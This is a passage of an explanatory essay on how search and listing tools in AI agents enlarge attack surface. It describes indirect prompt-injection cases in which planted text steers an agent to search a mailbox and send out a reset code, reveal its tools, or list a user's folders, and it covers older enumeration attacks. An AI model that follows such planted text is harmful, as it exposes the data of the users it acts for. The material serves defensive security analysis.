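# Listing and search tools as a security risk in autonomous AI agents

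## How agents find things, and how attackers reach them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. The tools are ordinary software that can, for example, open a file, send an email or run a program. Companies sell agents that write code, sort mail, book travel and work through internal documents. Many of these agents also have tools for finding things, which let them list the files in a folder, search a mailbox, or look up which other tools they have.

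Listing and search tools let an agent start from a vague request, much as a new employee can with a login and a search box. The tools also interest attackers, because they usually know far less about a target's files than the target does.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text and, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "never runs anything on its own." To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives the details the tool needs. Surrounding software reads the request, carries it out and sends the output back to the model.

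Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will process. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, a few facts about the computer the agent is working on, and the user's message. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and passes the longer prompt back to the model. This goes on until the model produces a message for the user and no further call. (The tool call that Bolin picks as his illustration is a listing of the files in a folder.)

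Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so a file name returned by the second tool call is still there at the fortieth, unless the software has condensed a conversation that grew too long. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before it returns control to the user. Everything the tools return goes into the same stream of text as the instructions, and most of the security problems with agents stem from this.

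### One request, three calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to find last quarter's supplier contract and summarise it. The agent has access to the company's online drive. The user doesn't give the file name and may not know it.

The agent first searches for files that mention a supplier contract and date from the right months. The results depend on the product. Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, which documents the tools that connect agents to Google Drive, says that each match comes with an identifier, the title, the folder that holds the file, the owner's email address and several dates. Unless the caller opts out, the agent also gets an extract of the contents, by default up to about 5,000 characters, or some 800 words. Ten matches can thus put a good part of ten documents into the prompt before the agent has opened any of them. The search tool in OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins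 and API integrations* returns only an identifier, a title and a web address for each match.

Suppose the search returns an unsigned draft, an old template and an invoice. The draft is in a folder named after the supplier, so the agent lists that folder next. Google's search tool can also list a folder, since it accepts a query for everything directly inside one. The agent now has an entry for every file in the supplier's folder: the signed contract, a price schedule, a rival firm's bid and an unrequested memo about ending the relationship.

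In the last call, the agent reads a document. OpenAI's version of the read tool takes one document identifier and returns the full text. The model then writes its summary, and the loop ends.

The agent could not have started with the read, because a read needs an identifier and the agent had none. Search and listing are discovery tools because their results show the agent things it could not already name. Those results also stay in the prompt. When the user sees the summary, the prompt still contains titles, owners and perhaps extracts from a dozen files irrelevant to the request.

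### How an agent learns which tools it has

A model can call a tool only if the prompt includes a text description of it. The description normally consists of a name, a sentence or two in plain language about what the tool does, and a specification of the inputs. Developers can write these by hand for a few tools of their own. For tools that other companies provide, most of the industry now uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) puts downloads of MCP's main software kits at close to half a billion a month.

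Under MCP, the company behind a service runs or publishes a server, a program that offers that service's tools. There might be one server for files, one for a database and one for error reports. The user's AI application connects to each server the user has set up and requests each one's tool list. It then merges the lists into a single registry for the model, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*. The user may never see this registry. Different users may also get different lists from the same server, because the Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to return only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. The specification also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call.

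Applications have a cost incentive to load the tool list once and keep it unchanged. Providers cache the processed start of a prompt to avoid recomputing it at every step, and the tool descriptions are near the start. Bolin lists changing the tools mid-conversation among the things that defeat this saving. Giving an agent a search tool for the first step and removing it for the second would be better for security, but each change would lose the saving.

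Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, that the model chooses tools based on free-text descriptions that the protocol does not validate. Whoever writes a tool's description can therefore influence what the agent does, and so can whoever writes a document that appears in its search results.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

When an agent searches a drive, its request has to identify the user it is acting for. Usually, the user signs in once and approves the connection. The agent's software then attaches an access token, a string of characters that stands in for the user's login, to each call. The drive therefore treats the agent's search as the user's own, and Google's documentation uses the term "requesting user" throughout.

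Users can approve broad or narrow access. Google's search tool accepts any one of eight grants, ranging from access to the entire drive to read-only access to metadata such as titles, owners and dates. The grants differ by type of access and type of material, and none corresponds to a task such as "summarise the supplier contract". A user who wants an assistant for whatever comes up next week will tend to approve the broad grant, and the agent can then access nearly everything the user can open. For most office workers, that includes many files they have never looked at, shared by colleagues years ago.

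On a personal computer, Codex runs its own command tool inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a program can touch. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

Least privilege, an old principle in security engineering, holds that a program should have only the rights its current task needs. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that looks after MCP, applies this to agents. It says a server's token should give access only to what its tools need, and tools that write should be separate from tools that read. Its example is GitHub, the code-hosting company, whose set-up for agents runs the MCP server in read-only mode and sends any changes through a separate job with its own permission checks. An allow-list limits which tools an agent can see.

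That works well when someone can say in advance what the task needs. In the contract example, strict least privilege would mean permission to read only one file, but nobody could have granted that, because half the job was finding out which file it was. Search and listing are hard to reconcile with least privilege even without an attacker, because they are most useful with broad access, which the principle is meant to prevent.

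### Prompt injection

Broad permissions matter more because agents do not reliably take instructions only from their users. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types something that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in an email, a web page or a shared document and waits for the agent to fetch it while working for someone else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling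 the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. Indirect injection is the main concern for agents with search tools, because these agents are designed to fetch text written by other people.

Marking the CV as data is not enough, and David C explains why by comparing the problem to an older one, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the form's contents to the database separately so that it never treats them as a command. This works because a database handles commands and data in different ways. A language model does not, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far.

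Applications use special markers to show where the standing instructions in a prompt end, where the user's message begins and which passages came from a tool. But Hofer and colleagues stress that only these markers distinguish the parts. The model processes a sentence from a stranger's email through the same mechanism as a sentence from its developer. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of the field by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), calls the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse".

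Developers train models to give some parts of the prompt more weight than others. This helps, but it creates only a strong tendency, whereas a parameterised query guarantees that a database treats input as data. David C thinks it quite possible that engineers will never fully fix prompt injection as they did SQL injection. He prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a high-privilege program that a low-privilege user tricks into acting for them. If a model will always be confusable, it makes sense to limit what it can do while confused. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between two developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. For example, an agent that has just read a stranger's email should be able to do only what the stranger could. The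 rule is attractively simple, but it would prevent much of what people buy agents for, such as answering a customer's email using internal files.

### How tests measure attacks and usefulness

Researchers measure this in simulated workplaces. One of the best known is AgentDojo, which Hofer and colleagues use. It has four settings: a bank, a travel-booking service, the team chat program Slack, and an office suite with email, calendar and files. Each test pairs a legitimate task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might want a summary of unread mail while the attacker wants the calendar sent to an outside address. The attacker's text appears where an outsider's text normally would, such as in the body of an email. When the agent has finished, a program inspects the simulated workplace to check whether, for example, the email was sent or the money was transferred.

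The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The task success rate is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Hofer and colleagues call this rate utility and measure it both with and without an attack under way.

Any proposal to make agents safer by taking tools away needs to measure both the attack success rate and performance on ordinary tasks, because neither figure means much alone. An agent with no tools has an attack success rate of zero, but it also can't complete any task that requires one. Hofer and colleagues found a less extreme case, in which the small open model Gemma3-4B resisted attacks better than the similarly small Qwen3-4B but was worse at ordinary tasks. They suspect it resisted attacks partly because it couldn't follow complicated instructions.

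An attacker who can send several emails also has a better chance of success than one who gets a single try. Against GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, the best attack method in the study succeeded in 4.7% of runs, but at least one of four separate attempts worked in 30% of test cases.

Checks of this kind can also miss harmful searching and listing, because they look for a finished result, such as a sent message or a deleted file. If planted text gets an agent to search a mailbox but the agent then sends nothing, the test will usually record a failed attack, even though the agent ran the search the attacker wanted.

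### Does finding things add a risk of its own?

In an example OpenAI uses to warn developers, a user asks an assistant to check their calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While researching, the assistant finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's mailbox and send it to an attacker's website.

The attacker in this story does not need to know which message holds the code, because the assistant can search for it with the user's permissions. One could argue that the search tool makes the attack practical. One could also argue that the tool is incidental, and that the damage comes from a model that follows strangers' instructions, permission to read the whole mailbox, and an open way to send data out. On that view, an engineer who fixed any one of those three could leave the search tool unchanged.

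The first question is whether an agent's ability to find things adds a risk beyond those of reading and sending. The second is whether the ability is useful enough to justify that risk, given that the user who wanted a summary of last quarter's contract could not have got one unless the agent could find the contract.

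## What counts as a discovery tool, and whether it is a separate risk

A discovery tool, such as the search or folder listing in the supplier-contract example, lets an agent learn of things it could not already name. Whether a tool qualifies depends on what the agent must know to call it and what the tool returns.

### Lookup, listing, search and tool descriptions

With a lookup tool, the caller has to know an item's name, and the tool returns that item or confirms that it exists. With a listing tool, the caller needs only a place, such as a folder or an account, and gets the names of everything in it. With a search tool, the caller needs only a description, and the matches can come from anywhere the tool reaches.

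A catalogue of tool descriptions lists the agent's own tools, so an outsider who gets the model to repeat the catalogue also discovers those tools.

A single lookup is not discovery, because the caller already had the name, but many lookups can add up to it. In one form of enumeration attack, someone builds an inventory without a listing tool by trying thousands of plausible names and noting which ones exist.

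Discovery also differs from access, which means reading a known item, and from action, which means changing something or sending it somewhere. Older computer security vocabulary tends not to separate discovery from access. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define a permission as a particular form of allowed access, and their example contrasts reading with writing. If reading and writing are the only categories, listing a folder counts as reading.

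*ATLAS* (2026), the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, makes finer distinctions. Its Discovery category covers learning what surrounds an entry point, Collection covers gathering data, and Exfiltration covers getting the data out. The entry on exfiltration through an agent's tools concerns tools that can write, for example by sending an email.

Products combine discovery and access to different degrees. Google's search tool returns extracts, so it does both in one call, whereas OpenAI's is closer to pure discovery. But even a title can reveal a lot. For example, a supplier could learn from a memo's title alone that a customer is considering ending their relationship.

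### Hard cases

If a system returns "access denied" for files that exist and "not found" for files that don't, an agent that requests a file it isn't allowed to read learns from the refusal that the file exists. The refusal leaks only that one fact, and the request counts as a lookup because the agent had already named the file.

Some refusals leak far more. A GitHub security advisory, *Mastra Docs MCP Server `@mastra/mcp-docs-server` Leads to Information Exposure* (2025), describes a flaw in a server that gave coding agents software documentation. The server correctly refused to read files outside its documentation folder, but then suggested nearby folders without checking whether those were also out of bounds. A prompt injection could therefore make an agent list folders elsewhere on the user's computer, including the home folder. According to the advisory, such a list can reveal security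 tools, cloud credentials and private projects. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw. A definition based on stated purpose would have classed this server as a reading tool, so discovery tools have to be defined by what they return, including when they fail.

A database query tool is hard to classify because it can fetch one customer's record by number, find every customer who owes money, list all the tables in the database and, with enough permission, delete them. Each call therefore has to be classified separately. A query for customers who owe money is usually both discovery and access, because it returns their details as well.

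The extreme case is a general command shell, which runs whatever command the model writes. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, treat running commands as the broadest kind of effect a coding agent can have, because an unrestricted command can read secrets, reach the network or install software with the user's privileges. A shell can also list and search, even if nobody meant to grant those abilities, so removing a separate listing tool from an agent that has a shell changes little.

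A limit on file reading can easily miss listing and search tools, as it does in CapScope, the system Bouras and colleagues built. CapScope gives each agent a set of folders it may read, but applies that limit only to the dedicated file-reading tool. Standard programs for listing folders and searching files run through the shell, and CapScope allows them even outside the permitted folders. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge this, and advise anyone who needs confidentiality to restrict the shell's file access with a sandbox.

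### The argument in three premises

The case that discovery tools are a risk in their own right, and too large a one for what they offer, runs as follows:

1. With read permission held fixed, discovery enlarges what an intruder can reach.
2. Controls that sort tools by whether they change anything overlook this.
3. The added risk exceeds the usefulness lost by limiting discovery.

An intruder here can be someone who never logs in and only steers the agent through planted text. A reader could consistently accept that discovery adds a risk (premise 1) and that many controls miss it (premise 2), but reject premise 3 because the risk is still worth taking. Reasoning can do much to settle premise 1, but premise 3 is about amounts and needs measurements.

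### Two agents and a thousand documents

Two hypothetical agents have permission to read the same 1,000 documents. One can also list them, while the other can open a document only by supplying its exact name. An attacker who wants as many of the documents as possible has planted text that both agents will follow. Since the agents have the same read permissions, any difference in what the attacker gets comes from the ability to list documents.

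The agent that can list needs one call to get the names, or a few if the results come in pages, and can then read everything. The other agent's success depends on what the names look like.

Suppose each document has a random identifier. *RFC 9562*, by Davis, Peabody and Leach, defines the standard for universally unique identifiers (UUIDs), which are 128 bits long. According to InventiveHQ, a developer-tools site, the version and variant markers leave 122 of those bits. In the random version of the standard, all 122 are random, which allows 2^122 values, or about 5.3 × 10^36. With 1,000 documents, a single guess has a chance of about 1.9 × 10^-34 of matching one. An agent that had made a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in twelve million of finding a document.

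Now suppose the documents have ordinary file names. People build these from a small stock of words, so an attacker might narrow them down to 20 departments, 50 kinds of document, 10 years and 5 version labels, which gives 50,000 possible names. If all 1,000 documents fit the pattern, one guess in 50 succeeds, and the attacker has an even chance of finding a document within about 35 guesses. These figures are invented and real folders are messier, but making the names a thousand times harder to guess would barely narrow the gap.

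Premise 1 therefore holds, though the size of the effect depends on how easy the document names are to guess. An intruder can reach only the documents that the agent both may read and can name. Discovery adds to the documents the agent can name without changing which ones it may read. If the names are random identifiers, a listing takes the attacker from practically no documents to all 1,000. With ordinary names, it saves up to 50,000 guesses. A patient attacker might still reach the documents by guessing, but this would take time and leave a long trail of failed requests.

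A system can allow reading without listing. On Unix, for example, an administrator can set up a folder so that users can open any file they can name but cannot see what else is there.

The thought experiment is simplified. An agent that cannot list documents may still pick up names from links, emails and documents it has opened. When the names are random, a listing shows that 1,000 documents exist but not which are worth reading. A search can find the password reset email from a description of it, so it may help an attacker more than a full listing, even though it returns fewer items.

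What attackers find also affects what they do next. MITRE's *File and Directory Discovery*, an entry on phones in a separate catalogue of ordinary computer attacks, notes that attackers may use the results to decide whether to infect a device fully.

### Sorting tools by whether they change anything

Many controls separate tools that read from tools that write, and treat the write tools as the main risk. PolicyLayer, a company whose gateway enforces rules on tool calls, classes folder listing as a low-risk read tool on its *list_directory* page and says read-only tools are "generally safe to allow by default." In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) also label search and read tools low risk, though they concede that a tool that is harmless by itself may be dangerous in combination with others.

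Sorting tools this way is reasonable because a user may never recover a deleted file or a payment, whereas a listing changes nothing. The division is also easy to check. But it measures only damage to the data and doesn't account for what an intruder learns, so it gives the same label to both agents in the thought experiment, the one that can list a whole drive and the one that can only open files by name.

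MITRE and the makers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, appear to disagree about how much discovery matters. The Discovery category in MITRE's ATLAS has nine techniques, according to PromptRiskDB's *Discovery*, a page drawn from the ATLAS data. One is finding out how an agent is set up, including which tools it has and which data sources it can reach. MITRE explains that an attacker can learn from this what they could do through the agent and whether it offers a way to get data out, such as email. The attacker can then pick the agents most worth attacking.

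MITRE grades the technique "Demonstrated". PromptRiskDB's *Tool Definitions* links it to a June 2025 exercise by the security firm Zenity. Zenity's researchers got a customer-service agent to reveal its tools and data sources, then used this information to extract customer data. They had built the agent with a Microsoft product, and Microsoft fixed the issue.

OpenClaw is an agent that acts across its user's systems and takes messages through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Its community has written a threat model organised by ATLAS's categories, which lists two threats under *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*. The first is tool enumeration, in which an attacker asks the agent what tools it has. The project has no specific defence against this, and rates the residual risk (what remains after existing defences) as low because "tools are generally documented." The second is getting the agent to reveal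 sensitive data from its current session. The project rates this risk as medium because data within a session is accessible by design.

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* does not include either threat in its risk matrix and makes no recommendations that address them. The matrix leaves out nine of the project's 22 listed threats, so the omission is not specific to discovery.

The two ratings can both be right because they measure different things. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains that the ATLAS grade reflects the level of evidence behind a technique's use, and a well-demonstrated technique may do little harm. OpenClaw rates the remaining risk. Its reasoning is sound for the built-in tools, since anyone can read about them online and an attacker gains little by asking the agent. But public documentation does not show which accounts a particular user has connected or which add-ons they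 have installed, and an attacker choosing a target would want to know that. The OpenClaw page also has no entry for an intruder using the agent to list its owner's files.

OpenClaw is therefore a poor example for premise 2. It rates tool enumeration low because the information is public, regardless of whether the request changes anything. PolicyLayer's controls fit the premise better, and so do CapScope's in how they treat shell commands.

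MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw also suggests that the risk from discovery tools should not be overstated. MITRE (2026) examined four incidents and demonstrations from January and February of that year. In one, a researcher found hundreds of control panels open to the internet and could read stored credentials for connected services. An attacker's ability to ask which tools an agent has looks minor by comparison. MITRE's table of techniques also has no row for Discovery, but this is weak evidence because the table covers only techniques that MITRE considered particular to OpenClaw.

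### The obscurity objection

Many security engineers would reject this approach because they see permissions as the security boundary. An agent should not have permission to read a document it must not disclose. If it does, anyone who takes over the agent can read the document too, and a careful defender assumes that they will find it. Hiding the document's name is security through obscurity, which fails as soon as somebody learns the name.

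Saltzer and Schroeder made a version of this point in their principle of open design, which Levchenko (2017) reprints in *Principles* for a university security course. They write that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on "the ignorance of potential attackers". File names make bad secrets because people put them in emails and links and mention them in meetings. An organisation that hides its file names may also feel safe enough to leave overly broad permissions in place. On this view, the question about the two agents is why either can read all 1,000 documents.

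Much of this objection is right, since permissions limit what an intruder can do and a listing cannot raise that limit. But the objection separates knowing a resource's name from having the right to use it, and security researchers have long argued that this separation is a mistake.

The classic case comes from Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*, the source of the term that David C applies to language models. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so it had permission to write to any file in its own folder, which also held the company's billing file. According to Hardy, some user "came to know the name" of the billing file and named it as the output file. The compiler overwrote it,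 and the company lost the billing information.

The user had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did, and nothing in the system checked whether the compiler's right should apply to a file name supplied by the user. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to keep them apart. GNU's *confused deputy* says more generally that the problem can arise when a system handles designation (saying which thing you mean) separately from authorisation (being allowed to use it).

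Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named in it. A capability both identifies a file and gives the right to use it. Under such a system, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

Most agents today work more like Tymshare's compiler. Bouras and colleagues write that agents' tools often carry ambient authority, meaning that naming a resource is enough to act on it. The agent can already open everything its user can, so an intruder who controls the agent lacks only the names, which a discovery tool supplies. In a capability system, a listing that let the caller open what it found would have to hand out a capability for each item, so it would clearly be granting access. In both kinds of system, deciding who may list things is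 partly a decision about access.

Saltzer and Schroeder contrast protection that depends on attackers' ignorance with protection that depends on keys. A random 122-bit identifier works much like a key, because people who know how the system works still can't guess it, whereas they might guess a file name like "Budget 2026". The objection that hiding names is only obscurity therefore holds against a defence that hides ordinary file names. It is much weaker against one that withholds random identifiers, provided that they are truly random and stay out of logs and emails.

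Obscurity can have some value even for ordinary names. In a footnote on the same page, Saltzer and Schroeder report that some people, especially those used to military security, think a secret design adds to the difficulty and danger of breaking in, "especially the risk of detection." They were discussing the design of the protection mechanism, but an attacker who must make thousands of failed guesses runs a similar risk. Software security also has a standard category for improperly exposed folder listings. GCVE's *Exposure of Information Through Directory Listing* counts 107 recorded vulnerabilities that refer to it.

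Still, Hardy's fix changed where the compiler's authority came from and did not hide the billing file's name. He considered having the compiler check for that name but rejected the idea because the folder held other sensitive files. An objector could therefore conclude that engineers should narrow permissions rather than restrict listing.

However, narrowing permissions often requires discovery, as it did in the contract example. CapScope also uses a listing to help set permissions. Before its agents read anything, a separate model call uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict which permissions the task will need.

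### A test of proportion

Premise 3 compares a risk with a loss of usefulness, so testing it takes two measurements of the same restriction. Let A₀ and A₁ be the attack success rates before and after a tool is restricted, and T₀ and T₁ the task success rates. Then:

- share of successful attacks prevented = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀
- share of completed tasks lost = (T₀ − T₁) / T₀

If restricting search prevents 60% of successful attacks and loses 5% of completed tasks, that supports premise 3, whereas figures of 5% and 60% respectively would count against it.

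Bouras and colleagues' experiment illustrates the comparison, although it mostly restricted writing files and running commands. They had a team of agents repair bugs in five small programs, and planted text meant to make the agents do something else. They ran each of four set-ups 75 times.

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Completed repairs | Attacks prevented | Repairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
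| No added restrictions | 47 | 72 | – | – |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 2% | 3% |
| One policy for each task | 33 | 68 | 30% | 6% |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 94% | 6% |

The fixed list lost about as much in repairs as it gained in security, because the attacks relied on ordinary-looking actions that the list did not forbid. CapScope did far better but lost four repairs. The size of that loss is uncertain, since the difference is small and three of CapScope's seven failures were runs that had fixed the bug but hit the time limit. The average CapScope run took 316 seconds, compared with 145 seconds with no added restrictions, a delay that neither percentage reflects.

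The percentages also treat an attack and a task as equally common and equally important. In ordinary use most tasks meet no attacker, while one successful attack may cost far more than one failed task. If p is the share of tasks that come under attack, H the harm from a successful attack and V the value of a completed task, the restriction is worth having when:

p × (A₀ − A₁) × H > (T₀ − T₁) × V

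With CapScope's figures, and one task in a thousand under attack, a successful attack would have to do about 91 times as much harm as a completed task does good. For an agent that handles payroll, that seems easy to reach. For one that tidies a hobbyist's code, it may not be. (The calculation is rough, because all of the runs contained planted text, and the loss on undisturbed tasks could be different.)

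A fair test of discovery also has to remove every other way the agent could get the same information. If researchers remove an agent's listing tool but leave it a shell, the agent can still list files, and neither success rate may change much. The result would then look like evidence that listing is neither harmful nor useful.

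## What listing and lookup have cost in older systems

Attackers compiled inventories long before AI agents existed. In a few cases, researchers, regulators or prosecutors have recorded what the inventories contained and how the attackers got them.

### A firewall that could list folders

In March 2019 an intruder copied data that the American bank Capital One kept in rented cloud storage. The intruder got in through a misconfigured firewall, a program that screens incoming traffic. The firewall had its own account with the cloud company, known as a role, with its own permissions.

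The U.S. Attorney's Office's criminal *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019) describes three commands. The first obtained the role's credentials. The second used them to list the names of the bank's more than 700 storage folders. The third copied data from the folders that the role had permission to read. Most of the data came from credit card applications, probably tens of millions, and it included about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. The news site Krebs on Security (2019) reported that the role could list all the files in any folder and read each one.

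The read permission was the worse mistake, because the listing permission alone would have given the intruder 700 folder names and no credit card applications. If the intruder had had only the read permission, they would have needed to get the folder names some other way. The complaint does not give the names, so it is unclear how hard they would have been to guess.

But the listing permission was the easier one to remove. Capital One told investigators that the role did not normally list folders. Removing the permission would have made the attack harder with almost no effect on the firewall's real work, which is about as good a result as the test of proportion can give. Any listing by that role was therefore also a sign of trouble. The bank's logs recorded listings on 22 March and 21 April, but the bank found the breach only after a stranger emailed it on 17 July.

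### Numbers that run in order

First American, a company that handles the paperwork for house sales, exposed more than 800 million images dating back to 2003 through its document-sharing application, according to the SEC (2021), the US financial markets regulator. Newsday reports that New York State's regulator found that anyone with a link to one document could open other people's documents by changing a sequential number in the web address. The company had known about the problem since December 2018 but didn't shut off outside access until May 2019, after a journalist contacted it.

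Security engineers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. An application uses an identifier in the request to fetch a record, without properly checking that the requester may see it. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its American and Australian partners, cites the First American case and two others. In 2012 an intruder obtained the personal data of more than 100,000 mobile device owners from a telecoms company's website, and in 2021 a group of phone-spying apps exposed text messages, call records, photos and locations from hundreds of thousands of phones.

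First American numbered its documents in sequence, so a visitor could have found them by counting upwards even if an administrator had removed every listing function from the system. Counting can also be harder to detect than guessing. CISA notes that certain error codes are associated with common enumeration techniques, but counting through a sequence with few gaps produces few errors.

CISA advises developers to replace exposed identifiers with random ones, such as the UUIDs in the example of the two agents and the thousand documents, but warns against using UUIDs as a security mechanism. Random identifiers stop people from finding records by counting, but a link that contains one still works for anyone who receives it, even by mistake. The main remedy is to check authorisation on every request for sensitive data. Where that check works, a stranger who knows the next number still can't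 get the data.

### Three and a half billion phone numbers

That remedy does not suit a service whose users are all meant to be able to look each other up. When someone installs WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, they can let it upload the phone numbers in their address book. WhatsApp's servers return the ones that belong to registered users. This is a lookup, since the caller supplies each number. But the server cannot distinguish numbers from a real address book from numbers generated by a program.

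Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, tested how far this could go. International phone numbers can have up to 15 digits, which allows far too many combinations to try. The researchers used public information about each country's mobile numbers to cut the total to 646 billion, then reduced it to 63 billion by working out which blocks of numbers were in use in countries with very large ranges. Austria's total fell from 511 billion to 480 million.

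The researchers queried WhatsApp from a single university server between December 2024 and April 2025, and made no attempt to hide. They expected WhatsApp to block them quickly. Instead, they could check more than 100 million numbers an hour, and at that speed the whole list would take about three weeks. They found 3.5 billion accounts, or roughly one for every 18 numbers tried.

For the accounts they found, the researchers could also get a list of linked devices, public encryption keys and various timestamps. For most accounts, they could tell from the keys' numbering whether the user had an Android phone or an iPhone. About 57% of accounts had a public profile picture and 29% had a public line of text, which in some cases gave the user's religion, sexual orientation or government email address. The content of messages stayed encrypted.

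Sometimes the existence of an account was itself sensitive. The researchers found 2.3 million WhatsApp accounts with Chinese numbers and 1.6 million with Myanmar numbers, though the app was banned in both countries. They deleted the data before publishing.

WhatsApp's statement on the study described the material as "basic public information" that people had made available to everyone. That is true of the photos and lines of text, but a person who lets anyone with their number see their photo has not obviously agreed to appear in a directory of half the world's phones. Gegenhuber and colleagues point out that such a directory stays useful for a long time. Of 488 million phone numbers scraped from Facebook in 2019, 58% were still active on WhatsApp.

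### Rate limits

The usual defence against enumeration is a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a user can make in a given time. WhatsApp had one in September 2019, of 60,000 numbers a day, according to slides that Gegenhuber and colleagues (2026) presented with their study. An earlier research group spread its queries over several devices, and still needed 34 days to check 50.5 million American numbers. At that pace, 63 billion would take more than a century. (The comparison flatters the limit somewhat, because the earlier group worked through the official app, which was slower than the direct connection used in the later study.)

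In September 2024, Gegenhuber and colleagues first told Meta that limits seemed to be missing. In April 2025 they reported that large-scale enumeration had worked, and Meta closed the report as "not applicable". Serious discussions began only at the end of August, after they sent Meta a draft and a publication date.

A simple cap on requests would have disrupted ordinary users, whose phones repeatedly query the same contacts. WhatsApp therefore began limiting the estimated number of different accounts each user has ever looked up. It also restricted how many public pictures and lines of text one user can fetch, and trained machine-learning models to spot likely scrapers. The researchers helped retest the measures and confirmed that they worked by early October 2025.

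Counting the distinct accounts each user looks up is a good measure because honest users look up far fewer than dishonest ones. A sociable person might look up a few thousand people in a lifetime, while the researchers looked up 63 billion numbers in a few months. A limit almost anywhere between those figures stops the enumeration and inconveniences hardly anyone.

### Keeping the lookup and removing the list

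Another defence changes what the system stores. Secure Shell (SSH) is a program that administrators and researchers use to log in to remote computers. It records the computers a user has connected to, along with their public keys, in a file called known_hosts, so that it can detect another machine posing as one of them. An intruder who has broken into the user's account can also use the file to find other computers to attack.

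In 2004 a single attacker used SSH to get into universities, supercomputing centres and military sites. At one of them, logs showed connections to the computers listed in a known_hosts file starting immediately after the attacker read it.

In *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting*, Schechter, Jung and colleagues (2006) measured how useful SSH's known_hosts files, which list machines a user has connected to, would be to an attacker. They collected data from 2,477 user accounts on 173 computers and found entries for 12,035 different destinations. An attacker who started from a typical computer in the study and could break into every machine listed would reach more than a hundred others in two steps and about 2,000 in three.

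Without the file, an attacker had to scan, trying addresses to see which ones answered. About one address in ten ran an SSH server on a densely populated academic network, but across the whole internet it was closer to one in 2,000. Each entry in the file therefore saved an attacker between 10 and 2,000 attempts. The saving was much larger for someone with a stolen password, who needed machines that would accept it. If the password worked on 1,000 distant accounts, finding the first by random scanning would take more than two million attempts on average. Scanning is also more likely to be detected, which Schechter and colleagues regarded as part of the benefit of forcing attackers to do it.

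Their remedy was to replace each name in the file with a hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the name but impractical to reverse directly. When the user types the name of a computer, SSH scrambles it in the same way and looks for a match. Lookup therefore still works, but an intruder who opens the file sees gibberish instead of a list of names. Users now need special commands to find or delete an entry.

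An attacker can still scramble likely names and compare the results with the entries in the file. Nearby addresses are an obvious place to start, because about 60% of the destinations shared the first half of their address with the computer that held the file. Schechter and colleagues designed a stronger version that would force the attacker to contact each candidate machine, but its users could no longer tell whether a computer was new to them or a familiar one whose key had changed.

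OpenSSH, the widely used free version of the program, added the simplest form of hashing in March 2005. One of its developers was lukewarm about it in a mailing-list thread, *known_hosts vulnerability?*, noting that attackers could get the same names elsewhere, such as from a user's saved command history. He thought hashing made the attack harder, "hopefully too hard for a worm" (a program that spreads by itself), but did not eliminate the problem. The study does not show how much harder, because it measured how useful the list was to an attacker, not how many attacks hashing prevented.

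### Very large address spaces

If there are enough possible names, guessing should be hopeless even without hashing. For years many engineers assumed this about IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. A standard IPv6 subnet, the portion of a network that might serve one office, has 2^64 possible addresses, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Trying them all at the speed of the WhatsApp study would take around 17 million years.

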